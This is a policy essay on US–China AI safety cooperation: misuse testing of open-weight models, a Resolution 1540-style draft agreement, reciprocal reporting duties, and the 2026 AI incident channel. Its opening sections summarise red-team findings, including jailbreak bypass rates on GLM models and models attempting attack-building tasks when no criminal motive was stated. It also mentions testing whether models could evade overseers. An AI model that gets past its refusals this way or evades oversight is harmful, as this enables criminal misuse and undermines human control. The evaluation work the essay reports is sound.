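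CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more careful and more favourable to the model it tested. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly criminal purpose, including sabotage and evading defences, and tried the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. This suggests at least one Chinese developer has made its model's refusals much harder to get round, although the DeepSeek test used different requests.

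The ten attack-building tasks mentioned no criminal motive, and GLM-5.2 attempted all of them. Defenders also build working attacks to prove that a flaw is real, so a model cannot easily distinguish them from criminals by the task alone. A criminal would therefore have reason to leave out the motive. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, but CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct.

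Results for GLM-5.3 are newer and worse. Fasano and colleagues report the bypass rates in the table and say that the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers agree that the model is capable. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking skills on 17 September. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI safety institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

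### Removing the knowledge instead

Refusals guard against misuse of an open-weight model only until users remove them by altering the weights. CAISI therefore treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Instead of relying on refusals, a developer can try to leave the dangerous skill out of the model.

Moonshot, another Beijing company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi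 K3.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, probably because a model that becomes much better at programming also becomes better at breaking programs. An attacker could also choose another model. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so Moonshot's restraint did not change how capable the best freely available hacking tool was. This is safety arbitrage between two Chinese companies, and Beijing could reduce it with a domestic rule, without a foreign partner.

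Moonshot acted without an international agreement and published a capability score to show what it had done. Chinese companies, at least, do not always keep such scores secret.

### Would shared misuse tests reveal capability?

Tests of a model's safeguards would often reveal its capabilities too. To learn whether a model will help with an attack, an evaluator has to let it try, and if it does not refuse, the evaluator sees how far it gets. CAISI took its ten attack-building tasks from ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and used the same set to rank the models' skill. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports both that K3's safeguards were weak and that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on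 average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5.

Sharing only the refusal rates would hide the gap, but it could also mislead. Suppose Model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and succeeds at 80% of those it accepts, while Model B refuses 20% and succeeds at 5%. Out of 100 harmful requests, A accepts 10 and completes 8, while B accepts 80 and completes 4. A government that saw only the refusal rates would wrongly conclude that B was the more dangerous model.

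The two sides could exchange testing methods and run the tests at home, as MacCarthy and Schonander suggest. Sheehan calls such exchanges "delicate but doable", delicate because working out how to test for a dangerous skill can be close to working out how to build it. A good set of hacking problems, for example, is also good material for training a model to hack. Sheehan would accept a technique that made a rival's model 25% safer and 2% more capable, but nobody knows in advance how much sharing a hacking test would increase either safety or capability.

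Little about open-weight models is still secret. Britain's AISI estimated in 2026 that the best of them trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The strongest American models are harder for outsiders to examine, and in July Washington was still restricting Mythos 5 to approved US users. Beijing would therefore learn a good deal from a joint test of every frontier model about American systems it cannot examine now, so American officials may be more reluctant than Chinese officials to agree to one.

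Beijing is more likely to object to who does the grading. According to NIST, CAISI's job includes assessing adversaries' AI and the state of international competition, so a Chinese official could reasonably see a CAISI safety test as part of that competition. An exchange limited to open-weight models would be a modest way around this. Each country would publish a set of plainly criminal requests, and its own institute would put them to the other country's open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM series. The institute would report only how many requests the models refused. Neither government would need the other's permission, and anyone with enough computing power could check the results.

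## UN Security Council Resolution 1540 as a model

UN Security Council *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which China and the United States both voted for, legally requires every UN member to stop non-state actors from misusing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States can comply without describing their own arsenals. An AI agreement against terrorists and criminals could copy much of the resolution's structure, though the parts about physical materials fit AI badly.

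### What the text requires

The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding duties on all states when it finds a threat to peace. The first three paragraphs contain the main duties:

1. States must not support non-state actors who try to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles and other unmanned systems designed to deliver them.
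2. States must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, or to attempt, assist or finance them.
3. States must control the weapons and "related materials" at home. They have to account for these items, protect them physically, police their borders against smuggling, and control exports, including the financing and transport behind them.

"Related materials" are materials, equipment and technology that could help someone make the weapons. Each item must also be covered by a multilateral treaty or arrangement, or be on a state's own control list.

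The binding paragraphs of Resolution 1540 begin with "decides". Elsewhere the Council only "calls upon" states to act, which is closer to a request. The best-known procedure, a national report within six months, is also a request of this kind, although it appears in a binding paragraph. In the debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), France's ambassador explained that the Council sets the goals and each state chooses its own penalties, regulations and practical measures.

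### From national report to matrix

States send their reports to the 1540 Committee, which consists of all 15 Council members. The committee's Group of Experts enters the contents in a matrix, a standard table that lists a state's laws and measures against each requirement of the resolution. A blank cell suggests a gap. The state can fill the cell by sending more information or passing a law, and if it lacks the money or expertise, it can ask for assistance. The committee then looks for another government or an international organisation willing to help.

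A state can also write a voluntary action plan. Costa Rica held its second workshop on such a plan in April 2026, with more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026). Germany paid for the workshop, and the courier company DHL explained how it screens shipments.

The Council first set up the committee for no more than two years. It renewed the mandate for two years in 2006, three in 2008 and ten in 2011. After two short extensions, Resolution 2663 of November 2022 renewed it until November 2032.

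Suppose a state has 40 nuclear warheads and a laboratory that stores anthrax. Its report might cite a law that punishes theft of nuclear material with 15 years in prison, name the office that licenses the laboratory, and explain that the laboratory must keep an inventory. The report would not include the inventory itself or the warheads' number and location.

Pakistan relied on this distinction when it voted for the resolution. Its ambassador promised a report within six months, but ruled out inspections of Pakistan's nuclear sites and refused to share any information that would harm its security programmes (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004). The resolution does not prevent a state from taking both positions.

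Reports expose some weaknesses. A blank cell under border controls could interest a smuggler as much as a donor. But it reflects a government's administrative capacity and reveals little about its military strength.

### How China came to vote for it

President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution in September 2003, and the five permanent members negotiated a text among themselves for months. An early version called for interdiction (stopping and searching shipments suspected of carrying weapons materials). The United States was already organising such searches with other countries through its Proliferation Security Initiative.

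The draft that the United States presented on 24 March 2004 no longer called for interdiction. In the transcript accompanying the Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004), a reporter said Chinese diplomats had described the removal as part of the final agreement, and asked whether the United States had traded it for China's acceptance. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, replied, "Well, look - any other questions?" In the open debate on 22 April, China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, confirmed that the drafters had deleted the reference to interdiction at China's request.

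China had kept the Council from endorsing the searches, but the deletion did Washington little harm. Negroponte said the searches would continue under existing law, and on the day of the vote the American delegate invited every state to take part.

Other governments won changes too. Between the March draft and the final text, the sponsors extended the deadline for reports from 90 days to six months and the committee's term from six months to two years. They also reassured states by adding references to disarmament. But they turned the March draft's request that states not support non-state actors into a binding duty.

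Wang said China voted for the resolution because it complied with existing international law. China wanted states to pursue non-proliferation peacefully and to protect developing countries' access to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Beijing had also already begun most of what the resolution required. Lieggi, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, described a Chinese white paper of December 2003 that set out stricter export controls and explained which agencies took part in licensing decisions. The controls included "catch-all" rules, which let officials block the export of an unlisted item if they suspect the buyer wants it for weapons.

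China has reported to the 1540 Committee, and it publishes similar information in its white papers. The State Council Information Office's 2005 white paper, *China's Endeavors for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, counts the unanimous vote on Resolution 1540 among the achievements of recent years and lists China's export control laws in an annex. The 2025 white paper has a similar annex. Chinese doctrine favours disclosing rules in this way, but these disclosures do not show how well China enforces them. Lieggi noted in 2003 that the authorities had punished some violators without releasing details of the cases.

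China still supports the resolution. In March 2026 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, urged states to strengthen their non-proliferation laws and warned that proliferators could misuse AI, gene editing and synthetic biology, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). In the same speech, Fu repeated Beijing's complaint about export controls.

### Twenty-two years of results

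| Measure | Latest published figure |
|---|---|
| States that have sent a first report | 185 of 193 |
| First and additional reports together | 539 |
| States with a named contact point | 157 |
| Requests for assistance | 33, from 24 states |
| Posts filled in the Group of Experts | 6 of 9 |

The first row is impressive for a request that carries no penalty. The second is less so, at just under three reports per reporting state over two decades. The 1540 Committee received additional information from only two states in one recent reporting period, so many of its files may be out of date. Comprehensive reviews took place in 2009, 2016 and 2022 (1540 Committee, 2025), and the next is due by December 2027. To prepare for it, the committee asked states to send new information for their matrices by the end of May 2026.

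Countries have been slow to pass export control laws. The resolution made export controls compulsory in 2004, but 22 years later, UNODA reports that only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, have passed such laws.

Disagreements among its members also hamper the committee. In 2025 it could not agree on a work programme, even after six revisions. The British diplomat who coordinated the 2026 programme told UNODA that it passed after one draft partly because it avoided contentious topics. The United States wants the committee's experts to have more freedom, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). One member's opposition has kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

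These figures cannot show whether the resolution has kept a weapon from a terrorist, because a prevented theft leaves no record.

### Criticisms of the resolution

Several Council members doubted in 2004 that 15 governments could legislate for the whole world. Algeria's ambassador said the Charter gave the Council no such mandate. Pakistan's ambassador added that the Council is unrepresentative, and that its five permanent members keep nuclear weapons and can veto any attempt to enforce their own disarmament duties. The resolution's sponsors replied that existing treaties left a gap concerning terrorists and that the danger was too urgent to wait for a new treaty. They also consulted widely and revised the text three times. Algeria accepted that the situation was exceptional and voted for the resolution, as did Pakistan.

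A second complaint is that states comply only on paper. A government can fill a matrix with laws that its police never use, and small governments struggle even with the paperwork. In Inter Press Service's *Gaps Remain in U.N. WMD Resolution* (2014), the non-proliferation expert Tariq Rauf said the reporting format was complex and strained many states' capacity. Defenders can answer that prosecutors need a law before they can charge anybody, and that reports show donors where to help. This is a fair reply for states that want to comply, but not for those that are pretending.

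The resolution also has no penalties, and the experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government that has not contacted them first, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Germany's ambassador said in 2004 that any enforcement would need a further Council decision. Many governments had feared that the reference to Chapter VII could justify the use of force, so the absence of penalties probably helped to win the votes. An AI version would face the same trade-off, because Beijing would probably refuse to sign an agreement with penalties, but some governments would only file reports if there were none.

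### A draft for AI

The draft below keeps the structure of Resolution 1540. The United States and China could adopt it as parallel commitments or propose it to the Security Council.

1. No state shall support a non-state actor that tries to use AI for a listed act. The listed acts are making a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, and disabling or extorting a hospital, a bank, or a power, water or telephone network.
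2. Each state shall make the listed acts crimes under its own procedures, along with attempting them, financing them and knowingly supplying a model for them.
3. Each state shall test which models could give serious help with a listed act, and keep its own list of those models.
4. Each state shall require the developers of listed models to log every access to the weights and protect them from theft. Developers shall also check customers who ask for the dangerous functions, and complete a set procedure before releasing any weights to the public.
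5. Each state shall report its laws, procedures and responsible offices within six months, and again every two years. It need not report which models are on its list, their test results or its computing power.
6. States may ask each other for help with these duties.
7. This text neither requires nor forbids restrictions on trade between states. It gives no state the right to inspect or act on another's territory.

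The draft replaces Resolution 1540's "weapons" with a list of forbidden uses of AI. Resolution 1540 can forbid non-state actors from possessing nerve agents because no private person needs one. A similar ban on powerful AI models would outlaw OpenAI and Moonshot, as well as every hospital that uses their products.

The text replaces "related materials" with the weights of models on a national list. Chips are also related to dangerous AI, but including them would turn the text into an argument about American export controls. Clause 7 leaves that dispute unchanged, so it plays the same role as China's deletion in 2004.

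Customer checks and a release procedure replace "export controls" because models usually cross borders as downloads or as answers from a server abroad. A government could make its release procedure strict or light, so China could go on allowing open-weight releases, but this flexibility makes the text weaker.

Under clause 5, a government would disclose its rules but keep the results of applying them.

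| Duty | What the state reports | What stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | The offences and the maximum sentences | Investigations and informants |
| Testing | The office that tests models | Scores and the list of models |
| Protection of weights | The security standard | Inspection results and access logs |
| Customer checks | Which customers developers must check | Names and refused requests |
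| Release of weights | The steps a developer must complete | What the tests found |

### Copies, companies and the missing treaty

An inventory shows when 25 kilograms of enriched uranium have been stolen, but not when a model has been copied, because the original stays in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. Clause 4 therefore relies on access logs, which can show that someone copied the file but cannot recover the copy.

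Controls on weights also lose their value faster than controls on uranium. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so guarding a closed model keeps others from getting similar capabilities for only about that long. Guarding weights would be useful for longer if governments also barred developers from releasing the most dangerous ones, which the draft doesn't require.

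Private developers are less of an obstacle than they seem, because Resolution 1540 already reaches companies through national law, and DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, screens customers and shipments against sanctions lists. But an AI company that delays a release may lose customers to a rival, while a courier loses little by refusing a suspicious parcel. Governments would also need testers as skilled as the companies' own, or the governments' lists would include only what the companies chose to mention.

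The hardest problem is that AI has no underlying treaty. Resolution 1540 takes its definitions from treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it leaves inspections to the agencies those treaties rely on. There is no agreed list of dangerous AI models, so the United States could list six and China none without either breaking its promises. The two governments could narrow the difference by comparing test methods, but the draft can't force them to agree.

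Without a treaty, the draft would also prohibit gangs from blacking out a city but leave military hackers free to do so. Brazil and Algeria made a related complaint in 2004, when they insisted that rules for terrorists should not distract from disarmament by states. The objection is stronger for AI-enabled attacks on power grids, because most states in 2004 had at least joined treaties against the weapons in question.

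### Other proposals to extend the resolution

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes widening Resolution 1540 to cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines for applying the new rules. Punzi sees a gap because the resolution seems to exclude dual-use technology. That reading looks too narrow because, although "means of delivery" must be specially designed to deliver the weapons, "related materials" include any technology on a national control list that "could be used" to make them.

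In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini suggests either amending Resolution 1540 or passing a new resolution on emerging technologies. Nicolini argues that the term "related materials" in Resolution 1540 does not already include AI, since states have never treated it that way. Either option would go much further than the draft above. The new resolution would cover autonomous weapons, control access to cloud computing for training, and create international oversight of private developers. China and the United States would both have reasons to refuse, and Nicolini acknowledges that agreement in the Council could take years.

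*Superintelligence Strategy* and *The Open-Weight Paradox* both draw on nuclear controls, but neither builds on Resolution 1540. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would keep AI from rogue actors by securing chips, research and weights and by making models harder to misuse. The draft leaves out chips and research secrets because covering them would bring in the rivalry between the US and China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with penalties that could escalate to export controls and loss of access to shared computing power. Such a body would deal with governments that only pretend to comply, but it would need verification that Beijing accepts only under specific treaties.

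Any new Council resolution would also face the American objection to centralised control, which Klare reported after the UN votes of 2025. The draft is less open to that objection because it leaves lawmaking to national governments, but Washington might still not accept a UN committee reading reports on AI.

As a smaller step that needs no new text, a government could treat a model that helps design pathogens as a related material under the existing definition and put it on its national control list. This would not cover attacks on banks or power grids, and other states would not have to follow. The committee could still encourage the step by adding AI to its 2025 voluntary guide on export controls. Since September 2025, UNODA has supported a British-led project on new technologies and the resolution, according to UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025). China, which has already raised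 AI in this forum, could propose the change at the 2027 review.

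## Equal obligations between unequal powers

Under the draft modelled on Resolution 1540, a country with six dangerous AI models would have to file the same kind of report as a country with none. This is procedural reciprocity, in which both sides owe the same procedure and neither must reveal which is stronger. The incident channel is another example, since each government would have to warn the other. But some duties that look equal on paper would still reveal the capability gap.

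### What is equal

Negotiators can choose what to make equal. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Equal limits suit rivals of similar size. Suppose the United States trained twenty large AI models a year and China two, and both accepted a limit of ten. American companies would have to halve their output, while Chinese companies could increase theirs fivefold. Chinese doctrine rejects equal limits for unequal nuclear arsenals. China's State Council Information Office assigns "special and primary responsibilities" to the countries with the largest arsenals, and expects them to make drastic cuts before other nuclear states join negotiations.

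Equal outcomes would require both countries to reach the same result, such as every frontier model refusing 95% of plainly criminal requests. A country whose models now refuse 40% would have much more to do than one whose models already refuse 90%. Each would also have to show its scores to prove that it had met the target.

Compensating concessions trade one kind of thing for another, as in the "chips for safety" deal that Washington turned down in 2024. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if Chinese officials want only that kind of bargain, because safety work needs sustained effort, which a half-hearted concession would not produce.

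Under procedural reciprocity, both governments might have to give notice 24 hours before a test, attend a yearly meeting, or sign a statement in an agreed form. The requirements are the same for both, even if one has far more to test.

### Twenty training runs and two

In a hypothetical case, companies in Country A complete 20 training runs above an agreed size in one year, and companies in Country B complete two. One of A's models fails A's safety tests, and its developer fixes it before anyone uses it. Both of B's models pass B's tests. The table compares six duties that A and B could accept on equal terms.

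| Duty | A sends | B sends | What the other side can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every large run | 20 entries | 2 entries | A trains ten times as often |
| Report each test result as it arrives | 20 results | 2 results | The same ratio, with dates |
| Report the share of models that passed the first time | 95% | 100% | A had at least 20 runs |
| Report on two runs of its choice | 2 reports | 2 reports | Nothing about the totals |
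| State once a year whether every model passed the first time | No | Yes | At least one of A's models failed |
| State once a year whether every model passed before use | Yes | Yes | Nothing about the totals |

The list amounts to a ranking. The percentage is little safer. A pass rate of exactly 95% requires at least 20 runs, so B learns almost as much from it as from the list. Reporting on two runs each hides the gap, but it covers all of B's runs and only a tenth of A's.

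A less obvious flaw is that the yearly answer about first-time passes depends on how many models each side trains. Suppose A's and B's engineers are equally careful, and each model has a 5% chance of failing its first test. B can truthfully answer yes in about 90% of years (0.95²), but A in only about 36% (0.95²⁰). After a few years B could guess that A trains many more models, and the public might conclude that A was careless.

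The last duty avoids this because A can answer yes once it has repaired or withheld any failing model. A country with no large models could also answer yes. However, each country would judge its models by its own tests, so the value of the answer would depend on the national authority behind it.

The leading country has secrets to protect too. If A lists 20 runs and its companies have released 12 models, B knows that about eight are still unreleased, and perhaps when each finished training. Washington's limits on access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 show that this worry is real. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that disclosure can hurt a country by revealing its strengths. If rivals know that it is far ahead in AI-enabled cyber defence, they may invest more in attack or find ways to compete that do not depend on hacking. American officials therefore have their own reasons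 to prefer the yearly answer over the list.

### The gap in late 2026

The real gap in hardware is large, though not exactly ten to one. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye, who work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, counted the cooling units visible in satellite photographs and estimated how much power the buildings could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

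Their November 2026 estimate was the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or very roughly 3% to 12% of the American site. Of the Chinese data centres they reviewed in depth, they thought only two others were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Two sites are a poor measure of two countries, but the figures for chip production also show China far behind. In September 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projected that Huawei would produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The gap will probably last. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind"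 in building their own chips, according to AsiaOne. He gave no figure, and four days earlier his government had tightened the controls meant to keep China behind. The gap in models is much smaller. For open-weight models, the British estimate is 4 to 7 months in hacking.

Satellite photographs limit what Beijing can hide by staying silent about its data centres. But Washington would still learn a good deal from a declaration, since the highest figure in Cottier and Bye's range is almost four times the lowest. Photographs cannot show how many of the chips were used for a single training run or how good the resulting model was, so Washington would learn more from a list of runs than from a list of buildings.

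### Launch notices between unequal nuclear powers

China has previously accepted the same obligations as a much stronger nuclear power. In October 2009 it and Russia agreed to notify each other of space launches and of launches of ballistic missiles that travel more than 2,000 kilometres towards the other country. Interfax's *Medvedev signs into law bill ratifying Russian-Chinese agreement on missile launch notification* also reports that the two governments keep the exchanges confidential. Each country could withhold a missile notice "in exceptional cases" for the first five years, and up to two a year for the next five. In December 2020 the two defence ministers extended the agreement for another ten years (gov.cn, 2020).

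Because the duty leaves out missiles fired in other directions, neither side can count the other's tests from the notices. An AI agreement could likewise tie notices to the danger for the other country. Each government might report any AI test that could reach the other's networks, but not its other training runs.

The agreement is weaker evidence about what China would accept from Washington. When it was signed, Reuters quoted Li Daguang of China's National Defense University calling missile launches "core state secrets rarely disclosed to other countries". Li took the agreement as a sign of how special the relationship with Moscow was. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has refused a similar agreement with the United States, citing operational security and intelligence gathering.

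China has also stayed out of the Hague Code of Conduct, under which 145 states promise to give notice of their missile and space launches. Members are also asked to report each year how many ballistic missiles they launched, and of what general class. Bondaz, Liu and Maitre (2021), in *The Hague Code of Conduct and China*, quote a Chinese official who distinguished transparency about "number" from transparency about "doctrine". In the negotiations, China asked for the transparency measures to be voluntary, and it did not sign after the other governments rejected this as watering down the code (Kerr, *Code of Conduct Aims to Stop Ballistic Missile Proliferation*). The compulsion, and perhaps the large audience, probably mattered more to China than the annual count, which only adds up launches that members have already announced.

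China's notice to the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024 was voluntary in this sense. The Pentagon welcomed the notice as "a good thing", according to the Arms Control Association's *China Conducts Rare ICBM Test Over Pacific*. China also notified Australia, France and New Zealand. Before its next test, of a submarine-launched missile in July 2026, Beijing gave Washington and Tokyo only hours of warning and Australia about 23 hours, according to Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026), in *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*.

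In August the United States and forty other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. China's ambassador dismissed the statement as "political" and denied that China's earlier notices created any obligation (nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026)). The 2024 notice is therefore a precedent for notifying a rival, but not for procedural reciprocity, because no rule bound both sides.

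Beijing's worry about intelligence gathering also has some basis. With longer warning, the United States could send ships and aircraft to record the dummy warhead's shape, speed and heat resistance (The Washington Times, 2026). In 2024 it sent an aircraft that collects such data. A 24-hour notice rule would apply equally to both countries but favor the one with more surveillance ships. Advance notice of a training run could likewise favor the country with better hackers and satellites, which would know when to look. An annual statement about models that have already passed their tests would not create that opportunity.

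Alberque and colleagues find that clearly defined bilateral notification agreements have survived, while broader and more intrusive systems have often failed. The United States and Russia still send each other launch notices under their 1988 agreement, even though their arms control treaties have ended. They later agreed to set up a joint centre for exchanging launch data, but it never opened.

### Agreeing on the words

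Military strength hardly matters when states write shared definitions. According to the foreword to the P5's *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), the five recognised nuclear powers set up a working group on a common glossary in 2011, and China coordinated it. The first edition appeared in 2015. The idea grew out of an earlier glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms compiled by American and Chinese scientists, according to the National Academies. The five arsenals ranged from a few hundred warheads to several thousand, but the states did not have to count warheads to agree on definitions.

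The yearly answer in the table would need a glossary of this kind. Suppose the agreed threshold for a large run is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and a company trains one model in three stages of 4 × 10²⁶ each. The stages total 1.2 × 10²⁷, but none reaches the threshold alone. The company must test the model if the stages count as one run, but not if they count separately. The word "passed" would cause more trouble, because its meaning depends on what each country tests for.

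Four years is a long time to wait for definitions in AI. The Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University has already published three reports on AI terminology, so officials could start by defining the five or six terms that a yearly statement requires and leave the rest for later.

### Export controls and hollow equality

A Chinese critic could accept all of this and still object that the equality is only formal. Washington restricts China's access to chips, and the equal rule it offers would leave the American lead in place. Signing the rule might also look like consent to the restrictions.

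An equal duty can also burden the weaker side more. Suppose both countries must put every large model through a standard test that occupies 10,000 H100-equivalents for a week. That is about 12% of Horinger and less than 1% of Colossus 2. The test would use a much larger share of China's scarcer computing power, and Chinese officials would be right to object. The drafters could fix this by setting the testing effort as a share of training compute, say 1%. Each country's burden would then be proportional to its training activity, and the country with more large runs would do more of the testing.

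The complaint about consent is harder to resolve through drafting. A clause saying that the agreement neither approves nor limits export controls would help a little, and Beijing accepted the incident channel in September without any relief on chips. But Chinese officials also have the more practical worry that disclosures would help Washington target the controls. A list of training runs would be very useful for that, so a simple yearly confirmation, which would be of almost no use, is a much better choice for as long as the controls last.

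Beijing might still ask the stronger country to do more, as it does in nuclear disarmament. Washington could meet this demand without giving up much by making the first yearly statement alone and inviting China to follow. Going first would also address China's old grievance about the return visit to Nevada that never took place.

### Free lessons for the side that is behind

The American objection is that if both governments describe how they test models, the country with better tests teaches more than it learns. Guest and Williams call this risk proliferation, meaning the spread of information about how to build more capable systems, and they distinguish it from the risk of revealing how capable a country's systems already are. The yearly statement deals with the second risk but would not make exchanging methods safer.

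Sharing AI safety research with a rival can also make the rival's models more capable. Training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it easier to control, but also more useful to whoever owns it, including an army. Research on how models work inside, which many people pursue for safety reasons, seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts. An American official who shared either with China in 2020 would have made Chinese models both safer and more capable.

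Political backlash may threaten an AI exchange more than leaked information would. Li Bin's essay for Brookings describes how nuclear scientists from both countries tried to restart their laboratory exchanges under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, after the Cox Report's accusations of spying had ended them. Li says the attempts failed because the American side would not acknowledge that the earlier exchanges had been "mutually beneficial". An AI exchange could end the same way if one congressional report accused it, fairly or not, of helping the Chinese military.

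The objection hardly applies to a yearly statement, which contains no methods. It matters for the comparison of testing practices that Bessent announced in November, where the choice of subject can limit the damage. Guest and Williams consider some technical subjects relatively safe to discuss, such as detecting when an AI system behaves abnormally, keeping several systems safe when they interact, and testing whether a model could evade its overseers. Tests for hacking skill would be a poor place to start because they can also be used as training material.

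Sheehan adds that the lessons would go both ways. Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing, with technical standards written by experts from companies, universities and government. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from that system without copying its censorship. They could, but the trade would probably be uneven, since a Chinese laboratory might gain more from one good American test than the US government would from a Chinese registration form. A more convincing argument that the exchange is fair is that American engineers have been able to learn from China's open-weight models for years, while Chinese engineers cannot examine the strongest American models as closely.

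## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The incident channel is the only operational AI measure the two governments have agreed on. Each has published only a sentence or so about it, which leaves most of the design open.

### The two texts

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, Washington time, and Xinhua's first report followed about six hours later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version in English. The table compares that version with the American wording, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

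| Point | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

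The White House said both sides had agreed to its term, "SI" (superintelligence), but Beijing's text, published after the American one, still used "AI". Trump prefers "SI" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, but researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far outperform people at almost everything. If an ordinary customer-service agent started emptying bank accounts, an official who didn't want to help could say it wasn't an SI incident, a problem the Chinese wording avoids. The presidents don't seem to have settled the matter since. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said after Shenzhen that they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

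"By November" would have allowed an October meeting, while "in November" fixes the month. The difference matters little for the channel, because both dates apply to the dialogue and neither text gives a date for the channel. The Chinese text is more urgent about trade and military communication. In it, the presidents "give instructions" for officials to carry out the trade agreements, and the two armed forces are to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The military memorandum appears separately, after the eight numbered items, so the AI channel is probably not meant to be a military line. Nobody has said whether a warning about a malfunctioning military AI system would go through the AI channel or the military one.

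Both texts use "incidents" without an adjective. The Chinese word, *shijian* (事件), can mean any event, accidental or deliberate, and a China Economic Net commentary repeated it on 1 October. A channel for accidents alone would be narrower and easier to run, but a government often doesn't know at first whether an incident was accidental or deliberate.

At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that the arrangement reflected the American approach more than the Chinese one, and asked whether China was changing its position. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated Beijing's preference for the United Nations and added that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. Beijing seems to see the incident channel as an addition to its multilateral programme.

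### What Bessent added, and what is still missing

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent narrowed the subject slightly by describing a direct channel for "serious" incidents, according to The Straits Times. He said that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models".

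That last phrase fits open-weight models badly, because their developers cannot see what other people do with them. The duty would be better given to the country where people are operating the system, since its police and companies can find out what happened.

The governments have not published answers to these questions:

- Who staffs the channel, and at what hours?
- What counts as an incident, and who decides?
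- How soon after discovery must a government send a warning?
- Must the other government reply, and with what?

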